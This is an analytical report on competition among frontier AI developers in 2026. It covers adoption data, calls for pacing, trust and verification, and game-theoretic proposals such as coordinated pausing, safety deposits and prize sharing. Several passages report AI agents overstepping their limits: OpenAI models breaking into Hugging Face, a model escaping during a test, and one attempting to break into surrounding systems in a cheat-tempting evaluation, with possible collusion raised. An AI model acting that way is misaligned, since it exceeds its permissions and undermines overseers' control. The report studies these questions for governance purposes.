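| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | not given |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's workplace adoption did not fall in any month after the break-in. Anthropic's lead grew from 2.9 percentage points in June to 4.0 in August, but it had already grown by 1.5 points in June, before the break-in. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported, so at most the break-in did not stop an existing trend. OpenAI's best month was September, when it launched Astra and also had to disclose its agents' behavior on government websites.

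A month after the disclosure, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that spending had moved in OpenAI's favor. According to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same data, OpenAI's business was growing faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed this to the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol and to disappointment with Anthropic's Fable 5, which was expensive and came with rules on keeping customers' data. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face, yet businesses were buying more of it a month later, so they either did not blame the model or did not care enough to give it up. Among Ramp's customers, OpenAI's revenue from metered use grew by another 2.1 percent in October, and Anthropic's by 0.5 percent.

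These figures can't isolate the incident's effect. New models came out, both companies cut prices, and the government's order in June had interrupted sales of Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI might have grown faster without the break-in. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts any payment in a month, so a business that halved its use of OpenAI would still appear as a customer. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, while 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least half of the paying businesses must therefore have paid both, and they could shift work between the two without changing these percentages. Ramp's sample also overrepresents technology companies and leaves out many large companies, which may take longer to change suppliers.

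A large loss of customers should still have been visible, but there is no sign of one. In the exposure model of Han and colleagues, the risk of losing customers can make developers careful. If real customers barely react to an accident, that risk is too small to encourage caution, and rivals have little to gain from the accident.

Customers did not turn against AI in general. The share of businesses that pay for it rose from 55.9 percent in September to 56.8 percent in October. Among the 1 percent of companies that spend most on AI, monthly spending per employee fell in August from $7,976 to $7,205, which could have been a sign of contagion. Ramp instead blames summer holidays, falling prices and a switch to cheaper models, and by October the figure was about $10,200. For 2026 as a whole, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates business spending on AI at $177 billion,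 more than four times the year before. (Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the direction is not in doubt.)

Few businesses turned to Chinese models. Ramp's closest measure is the share of AI customers that use platforms offering many models, including Chinese ones. That share rose from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June and 6.4 percent in August, so it grew at about the same pace after the incidents as before.

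xAI made the clearest gain, doubling its share between June and October. Most of the increase came in October, long after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Kharazian credits it to a good coding product and a popular agent. Few customers, if any, left OpenAI over its September disclosure, since its share held steady that month.

Investors' reactions are harder to judge, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. But Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the chief executives called for a slowdown in September. Those investors were reacting at least partly to the prospect of restraint, which gives a company another reason to avoid it.

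That same weekend Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. Anthropic published a draft of its own in late October and completed the offering before the end of the year. This is probably the most tangible advantage either company gained over the other after the incidents. But Anthropic had also had incidents and a pause, so investors were not simply rewarding a safe company.

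### The calls for a common rule

Industry leaders began asking for common rules before the break-in became public. In mid-July, Hassabis proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models from every company. The requests became more frequent and more direct after the incidents. In August, following the employees' July statement, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

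Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a second wave of alarm in early September. On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, an AI that can do some of its researchers' work. The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Coxon resigned two days later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

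Over the weekend of September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to deliberately slow the improvement of its best models. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. (Amodei's plan for a law came later.)

Developers' calls for a rule that binds everyone are what the theory predicts if they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing but can't rely on each other. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies themselves see the race as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But the calls aren't enough to tell which game it is, because developers would ask for such a rule in either a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer that expected the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself would also ask for it.

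Martin considers the break-in one of three causes of the public's alarm, along with Anthropic's report on people who had tried to use Claude for research that could help with biological weapons, and the slow accumulation of warnings and personal experience with AI. The speed of progress was also frightening people. Two days after Pachocki's warning, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The break-in made the other reasons for alarm easier to believe, because it had already shown that a developer could lose control of its models.

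A company risks little by asking for a rule that no government intends to make. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before Amodei's essay, and later that month President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature, warned that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Such opposition is difficult to reconcile with the claim that only the lack of a common rule prevents restraint, since the audits would apply to competitors as well. Still, a company that sincerely wanted a common rule might dislike a particular state's version.

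### Whether the pace fell

Releases did not become noticeably rarer. Four leading developers launched models within 72 hours in September. Rike and Buchanan's newsletter lists the following in October:

- By October 9, Mistral of France had announced Large 4, the American company Reflection AI had released its main open model, and Anthropic had launched Haiku 5.5 with a 90 percent price cut to match a cheap OpenAI model.
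- By October 16, Meta had reached the frontier with its Muse Wonder models, as Rike and Buchanan put it.
- By October 30, Google had launched Gemini 4 Carbon, its second frontier model in a month, and OpenAI had released a better version of Terra, one of its cheaper models.

By early December Google had also released Neon. Restraint was harder to find, although Anthropic did delay its next training run in November.

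The number of releases is only a rough guide to whether developers slowed down, since they had done much of the training for these models before the summer. Delaying a training run in August may not affect releases until months later. Companies can also slow down in ways outsiders can't see, as Anthropic did.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should pace themselves by taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than by delaying for a fixed period. A short pause could be enough, and OpenAI has some evidence that its newer model, Astra, is safer. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI itself designed the test, ran it and decided that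 the result was good enough. It also credits alignment work that began long before the pause, so the extra weeks may have contributed little.

The pauses were small compared with the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where developers stay at half speed for as long as safety research requires. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything for the five and a half weeks that its largest training run was on hold, its average speed over the year would have fallen by only about a tenth. It stopped much less than that, and none of its competitors except Anthropic announced a pause in training.

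## What developers know and believe about one another

By mid-September 2026 the leaders of four developers had publicly supported a slowdown, yet most of their companies carried on as before. Even a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may keep racing if it doesn't trust the others. It may suspect that a rival hopes to exploit a slowdown. It may think the rival is sincere but doubt that it would keep a promise under pressure from investors, customers or another company's new model. Or it may have no way to check what the rival is doing.

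The trust threshold is the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which a developer does better to restrain itself. In the RAND example with a danger of 25, it is 64 percent. To meet it, the rival must be likely enough both to want mutual restraint and to stick to it. Suppose a developer is 80 percent sure that its rival wants mutual restraint, and 75 percent sure that a rival who wanted it would stick to it. The chance of restraint is then 60 percent, which is below the threshold, so the developer races even though it considers each condition likely.

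The ability to check on a rival is separate from that probability but can change it a great deal. If an outside evaluator who is right nine times out of ten reports that the rival is holding back, the developer's confidence that it is rises from 60 to 93 percent, while the opposite report lowers it to 14 percent. Developers who could watch each other constantly and respond at once, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would hardly need to trust each other's motives.

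Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed high trust among five conditions that help developers cooperate. The other four are essentially the payoffs of the game: a large shared gain from cooperation (R), little to lose by cooperating alone (S), little to gain by exploiting others (T) and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (P). All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they believed that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful than competition allows. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A developer that sees its rival this way expects the rival to race, so it races too, which confirms the rival's low opinion of it.

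### What the leaders have said

Hassabis had already tentatively supported a pause in January, if every competitor joined. Altman did not sign the employees' statement in July, but in an interview published the same day he said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

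The September 12 statements were stronger in tone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* when each response to Amodei's essay came. Elon Musk, who had not joined the industry's calls for a slowdown that summer, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

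None of these three replies included a speed, a date or a condition. If a developer says "I will delay my next training run if you delay yours," a rival knows what it has to do and can easily recognize a broken promise, which isn't true of "I agree that we need to pace."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would unilaterally let independent evaluators work inside the company, but that limits on the pace of progress would need the whole industry. Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. Limits on pace therefore depend on other developers, who had not agreed to any, and on a lead that no one can measure precisely.

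According to *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, Altman said that anyone who thinks OpenAI wouldn't pause for fear of losing business deeply misunderstands the company. His decision to delay OpenAI's share offering for safety work is better evidence of his motives than a post on social media, because OpenAI gives something up by delaying. But the delay may have suited OpenAI anyway. 华尔街见闻 notes that Altman had reportedly wanted to sell shares as early as the fourth quarter, while OpenAI's finance chief thought the company was not ready, with up to $600 billion promised for servers over five years.

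David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. That is some evidence that OpenAI was sincere, though it had just had to disclose more misbehavior by its agents.

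Leaders of the AI developers have accused one another of dishonesty. Musk calls Altman "Scam Altman". In February 2026, Anthropic ran television advertisements mocking chatbots that carry ads, and Altman called the advertisements dishonest. A month later, a memo leaked in which Amodei accused OpenAI of lying about its contract with the Pentagon. Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. These quarrels can affect whether one executive would take another's word on something more important, though none of them involved an accusation of breaking a safety agreement.

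### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also written their expectations of each other into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, is the company's policy on severe risks. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

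The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has an appendix on competitors. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
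| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific |

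The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows, and it probably describes the race in late 2026. Anthropic admits that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine" which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises do not cover, and it had already clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic 2026).

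Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, was much firmer. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments, and revised it in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

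Anthropic withdrew its firmest promise because, it said, if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore responding to what it expected its rivals to do, which is a clear example of how low trust can weaken restraint.

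Other developers have also made their caution conditional. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework say that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A dangerous Meta model could therefore look acceptable because a competitor had carelessly released an equally dangerous one first.

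A conditional promise of this kind can support restraint. OpenAI's clause works rather like the punishments in a repeated game, since a rival that skips safeguards can't count on OpenAI to keep its own safeguards strict forever. A cautious rival can also learn from the clause that OpenAI starts with restraint and will announce any change. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to prove that they are careful.

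The same clauses can also let one developer's weak safeguards loosen everyone else's. Suppose a developer desperate for customers releases a high-risk model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may then loosen its requirements, as long as they remain stricter than that developer's. Anthropic no longer has evidence that every competitor has contained the risk, so its second promise lapses. Google DeepMind can point out that others have not adopted similar protocols. Within a few months, the first developer's decision could lower standards at all four companies without the other three breaking their policies.

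OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this. If the careless model has already created most of the danger, as the RAND model assumes of a single racer, a second one adds little, and OpenAI could honestly conclude that loosening its safeguards makes no meaningful difference. The condition constrains OpenAI more if each additional unsafe model adds its own danger.

The two companies' clauses also differ in how easily others can observe their conditions. OpenAI's clause starts with the release of a model, which anyone can observe. Anthropic's promises depend on models that competitors "will soon develop", which competitors usually keep secret, and its promise about careful competitors applies only after proof of their safety. If every developer waited for that kind of proof, none would go first, much as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* may all continue because each is waiting to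 see another stop.

### Rivals that cooperate anyway

Developers that insult and sue each other can still work together. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could test properly. They published the results in August, including unflattering ones. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

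Early that August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. So the two companies worked on a joint safety project while in a commercial dispute.

Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

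That week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. According to Stan, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses to it as acceptance. Whatever the suit's merits, it gives companies a reason to say less in public about their plans, even though their competitors need them to state those plans plainly.

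Developers agree fairly easily on principles. When Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July, Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and even Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

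So far, however, developers have given up little by cooperating. The 2025 tests covered models that were already on sale, and sharing information about hackers or flaws helps every developer without threatening anyone's lead. Companies that cooperate in these ways may still be unable to agree on which of them delays a training run.

Hostility between developers is also weaker evidence against restraint than it looks. In 2025 Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers with signing bonuses that Altman said were as high as $100 million, and OpenAI's head of research told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home. Musk has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over what he considers a betrayal of its founding mission as a charity, and in 2025 his company xAI accused OpenAI in court of hiring people to obtain trade secrets. These fights are over money, people and control, and competitors in many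 industries have such fights without cheating on safety rules.

All this hiring also means that developers know a good deal about each other. Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also came from OpenAI. People who have worked together for years have some idea of what a former colleague would do under pressure, which is more than rival governments usually know about each other. This may not make them more trusting, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction.

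Broken safety pledges are more worrying than insults or lawsuits. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in charge within a year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause. The companies made these pledges to the public, not to competitors, but they did not keep them while racing one another. Rivals could use these examples to judge how long an agreement would last.

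Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the companies almost always become much more interested in these practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Developers can copy a rival's good practice without trusting the rival, so copying is a useful way to improve safety when trust is low.

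Setting an example works less well for speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, and that this leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the field. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is staying ahead to be a good influence or to win.

### What rivals cannot see

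Most importantly, developers don't know how capable one another's unreleased models are. Other companies learned about the stronger of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in because it escaped during a test. They might never have heard of it if the test had gone as planned.

How sure a developer must be of its rival's restraint before holding back depends on which of them is ahead. Suppose the danger is 25 in the earlier example, where one developer falls behind during a pause. The developer that is ahead should hold back if it is at least 59 percent sure that its rival will too. The one that is behind has more to gain by racing against a cautious leader, so it needs to be 89 percent sure. If they were level, both would need to be 64 percent sure. A developer that can't see its competitors' progress doesn't know which of these figures applies to it, or how much reassurance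 the others need from it.

OpenAI's first account of the break-in left a lot out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes how several people publicly demanded more in the following days. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the main agent had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behavior to itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for companies across the industry to be more open about how they use AI internally, not just about tests before a release.

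OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. The full account from METR and Redwood appeared about five weeks after the disclosure.

Of the people Forlini quotes, only Schulman worked for a competing developer. Most of their questions were about how the attack had happened and how others could learn from it. Such questions don't imply distrust of OpenAI's motives, since a competitor running similar tests would want the answers even if it trusted OpenAI completely.

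In October 2026, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

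A competitor that had read only the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. That matters for trust because a company that cannot reliably monitor its own models might break an agreement without knowing it. But Anthropic had let an outsider see the unpublished examples, and its policy allows such reviewers to publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. A competitor that knew all this could reasonably have less confidence in Anthropic's monitoring but more confidence in its willingness to let others check.

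Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside each developer, much as supervisors work inside some banks. He regards this access as the key to verifying any promise about pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that within days Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By November Anthropic had begun working with its first embedded evaluators.

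Evaluators only help if people trust them. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports doubts about some evaluators' close ties to the industry and the investors and funders they share with it. Evaluation is also getting harder because developers run thousands of partly autonomous agents and newer models reveal less of their reasoning. A developer that relies on an evaluator's report has to believe that the evaluator is independent and could have noticed a secret training run.

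### Bad motives or missing checks

The public evidence better fits the view that developers can't check on one another than the view that they generally distrust one another's motives. In January, Amodei questioned whether anyone could enforce a pause. In its policy, Anthropic assumes that competitors might contain the risk and admits that it may not be able to tell whether they have. The demands on OpenAI in July were for facts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let evaluators in before any law required it, which a company secretly planning to exploit a slowdown would have reason to avoid.

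Evaluators who check a developer's safety practices do not necessarily learn how fast it is moving, so a developer can let them in and still race. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Companies may also say less about their competitors' motives in published policies than their executives do in private.

Employees' views are only somewhat better known. *Pacing the Frontier* asked people to support tools for slowing down, but did not ask whether they would accept a pause if competitors also paused. Because it was a petition, it also can't show what the majority who didn't sign think. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to its staff, told Mills that the companies keep debating among themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good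 guys". If so, a company's actions are even harder for competitors to predict, because the company itself has not decided what to do.

Outsiders are more suspicious of AI developers than the developers seem to be of one another. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, says the critical barrier is a lack of trust in the industry and in the safety advocates who come from inside it. This is separate from the problem of trust between developers, but it makes that problem harder to solve, because governments and the public may not trust an agreement that the companies negotiated and checked among themselves.

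Better checks would not be enough if developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and expect the next model to decide the race. They would see a rival speed up but be too late to respond. An evaluator who confirms that a company is holding back today also cannot promise that it will do so next year. Anthropic changed its pause commitment openly and under its own rules, so an inspection would have found no violation.

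A promise that will survive competition is the least plausible of the three things a developer might want from its rivals at present, but it might not have to become much more plausible. The developer that was 80 percent sure of its rival's motives and 75 percent sure the rival would keep its word had a combined confidence of 60 percent, just short of the 64 percent it needed. If something made it 80 percent sure the rival would keep its word, it would reach the threshold without thinking any better of the rival's motives.

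## Rules that could make restraint hold after an incident

Developers will probably accept more limits in the weeks after a serious incident than at any other time. Those limits then have to last through the following year, when people are less frightened and a competitor has a better model on sale. Which rules could last depends on why developers race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which the economist Li Gan published in November 2026, tries to quantify those reasons.

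### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan follows three equal developers through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

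The three developers compete for a commercial prize, and every month of head start improves a developer's odds of winning it. They also share a risk, because a catastrophe at one company destroys what all three hope to gain. Safety researchers learn more every month, so going slower is less dangerous.

Suppose a rule makes all three developers finish a month later. None gains on the others, but each loses 0.25 percent of the value of its earnings by waiting longer for them. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 points. When the risk is small, a point is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

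A developer that slows down alone loses the same 0.25 percent, plus about 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. It removes only a third as much danger as a joint delay would, since the other two carry on. So it slows down alone only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 points. In general, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan sets r to 0.25 percent, κ to 0.075 and π to 0.5.

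| | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the harm to its rivals as its own | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may cost at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

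Gan uses the two middle cases to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of developers ignoring harm to their rivals. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 points. If speed no longer affected who won, the risk would fall by 63 points. If developers already counted the harm to their rivals, ending the contest would lower it by only 27 more. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent or 39 percent of the reduction, depending on which cause Gan removes first, and 65 percent on average. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. If a developer counts only a third of the harm it does, the danger must be three times as great to outweigh any reason it has to hurry.

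If only one developer adopts the slow pace, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves, because the two rivals are still competing with each other.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a hypothetical example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability, then sets the value of a head start at a level that would lead them to choose this. The model therefore shows how much the prize must matter if developers race that fast despite that much danger, but it can't show that the prize drives real developers.

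If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent, but competition's average share of the blame drops to 44 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because impatience alone would make developers go faster than that.

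The benefit of delay also depends on what safety researchers do with the time. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. A developer that spends 0.06 percent of its computing on capability has practically stopped. Models improve under Gan's common rule mainly because computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. Somebody would have to pay for the chips while the models barely improved. The advantage of a common rule over one developer's sacrifice is easier to believe than the 69-month figure.

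### Pausing together

A common rule doesn't have to apply all the time. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme in 2023 that comes into force only when somebody finds a dangerous model. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already on sale and publishes no related research.
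3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the test that started the pause.

This scheme removes one disadvantage of caution. In the RAND example, a developer that fell behind while investigating its own accident would match a rival's restraint only if the shared danger exceeded 24. If the rival pauses at the same time, nobody falls behind, and the threshold stays at 16. The scheme also sets out in advance what everyone must do after an alarming discovery, and a failed test is enough to trigger it. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and told the public only weeks later.

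The steps alone do not make racing less profitable. That depends on who enforces them, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Money or prestige may outweigh the pressure |
| Contract between developers | The developers, through agreed penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
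| One auditor for all | The auditor, under a contract with each developer | Developers must trust one organization with great power |
| Law | A regulator with the power to fine | Laws take time, and companies lobby to weaken them |

A penalty has to be larger than what a developer gains by cheating, and Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to revenue. They consider the shared auditor the most promising version for the near future and think the law should eventually require pauses. They add that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to any developer that ignored one.

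All four versions rely on the tests, and developers could train models to pass them without making the models safe. Keeping some of the tests secret would make that harder. A developer might also raise a false alarm to slow its rivals, either to protect its lead or to catch up. Alaga and Schuett reply that a false alarm would require several teams to cooperate, and any of them might include a whistleblower. Their scheme doesn't specify which models count as "similar", so after a real failure competitors would have a strong incentive to argue that their own models were different.

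### What audits can do alone

Audits make carelessness more likely to be discovered, and rivals can use them to check whether a developer is keeping its promise. But they don't change the value of winning. In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety work by racing harder. If auditors got every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, the developers would put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

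Making safety research more productive has a similar result. A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk to 63 percent if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so the risk ends at 66 percent. Audits are still worthwhile by these figures, since most of the benefit remains.

An auditor's findings also need consequences. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can publish criticism, but the company can choose not to act on it.

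### Money at risk before deployment

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that a shared disaster cancels out of each player's decision. The paper also proposes a penalty that would not cancel out, because it would fall only on the player that deploys.

Suppose the probability of success in Tan's race is 0.8, each of the two players loses 100 in a disaster, and the investment is 10. A player then deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile for the two players together only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Each player's expected loss from disaster is 20, so their combined loss plus the investment is 50. With an 80 percent chance of winning the prize, it must be worth 62.5 to cover that.

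Tan would have a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying its AI. The developer gets the money back if the AI proves safe, and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty has to come before the disaster because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential one. Under Tan's formula, raising the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5 requires a deposit of 200 here, twice one player's loss from the disaster.

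That figure may be too high. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only when the AI fails, which happens 20 percent of the time. Under the rule Tan describes in words, a developer without a certificate always loses the deposit, so 40 is enough, because (10 + 40)/0.8 is also 62.5. The lower figure makes the idea more practical for accidents that society would survive. No company could post either amount to cover human extinction, as Tan concedes about the larger one.

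A smaller deposit of 10 still helps by doubling the threshold to 25. But a developer that expected a prize of 1,000 would readily give up a deposit of 40, so the other way to slow the race is to make winning less valuable.

### A share for the loser

If the loser of the race receives a share s of the prize, the winner keeps 1 − s. Coming first is then worth only the difference, 1 − 2s, and with Tan's numbers a player deploys once the prize exceeds

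10 / (0.8 × (1 − 2s)).

For this to equal 62.5, 1 − 2s must be 0.2, so the loser must receive 40 percent. Neither player then deploys before it is worthwhile for both. In general, with success probability π, cost of disaster D and investment I, the share is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

If each player would lose 200 in the disaster instead of 100, the share rises to 44 percent. As the disaster gets worse, the necessary deposit grows without limit, but the share never passes 50 percent. The two can also work together. If the loser gets 25 percent, a deposit of 15 has the same effect as a deposit of 40 without sharing.

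Equally matched developers lose nothing on average by agreeing to this, because each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. A favorite with a 70 percent chance of winning does lose, because it would expect 54 percent of the prize instead of 70. Developers would therefore find it easier to sign while the race is close, as it was in late 2026, than after one has pulled ahead. Tan's version has to pay the competitor, whereas the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modeled sends part of the winnings to good causes.

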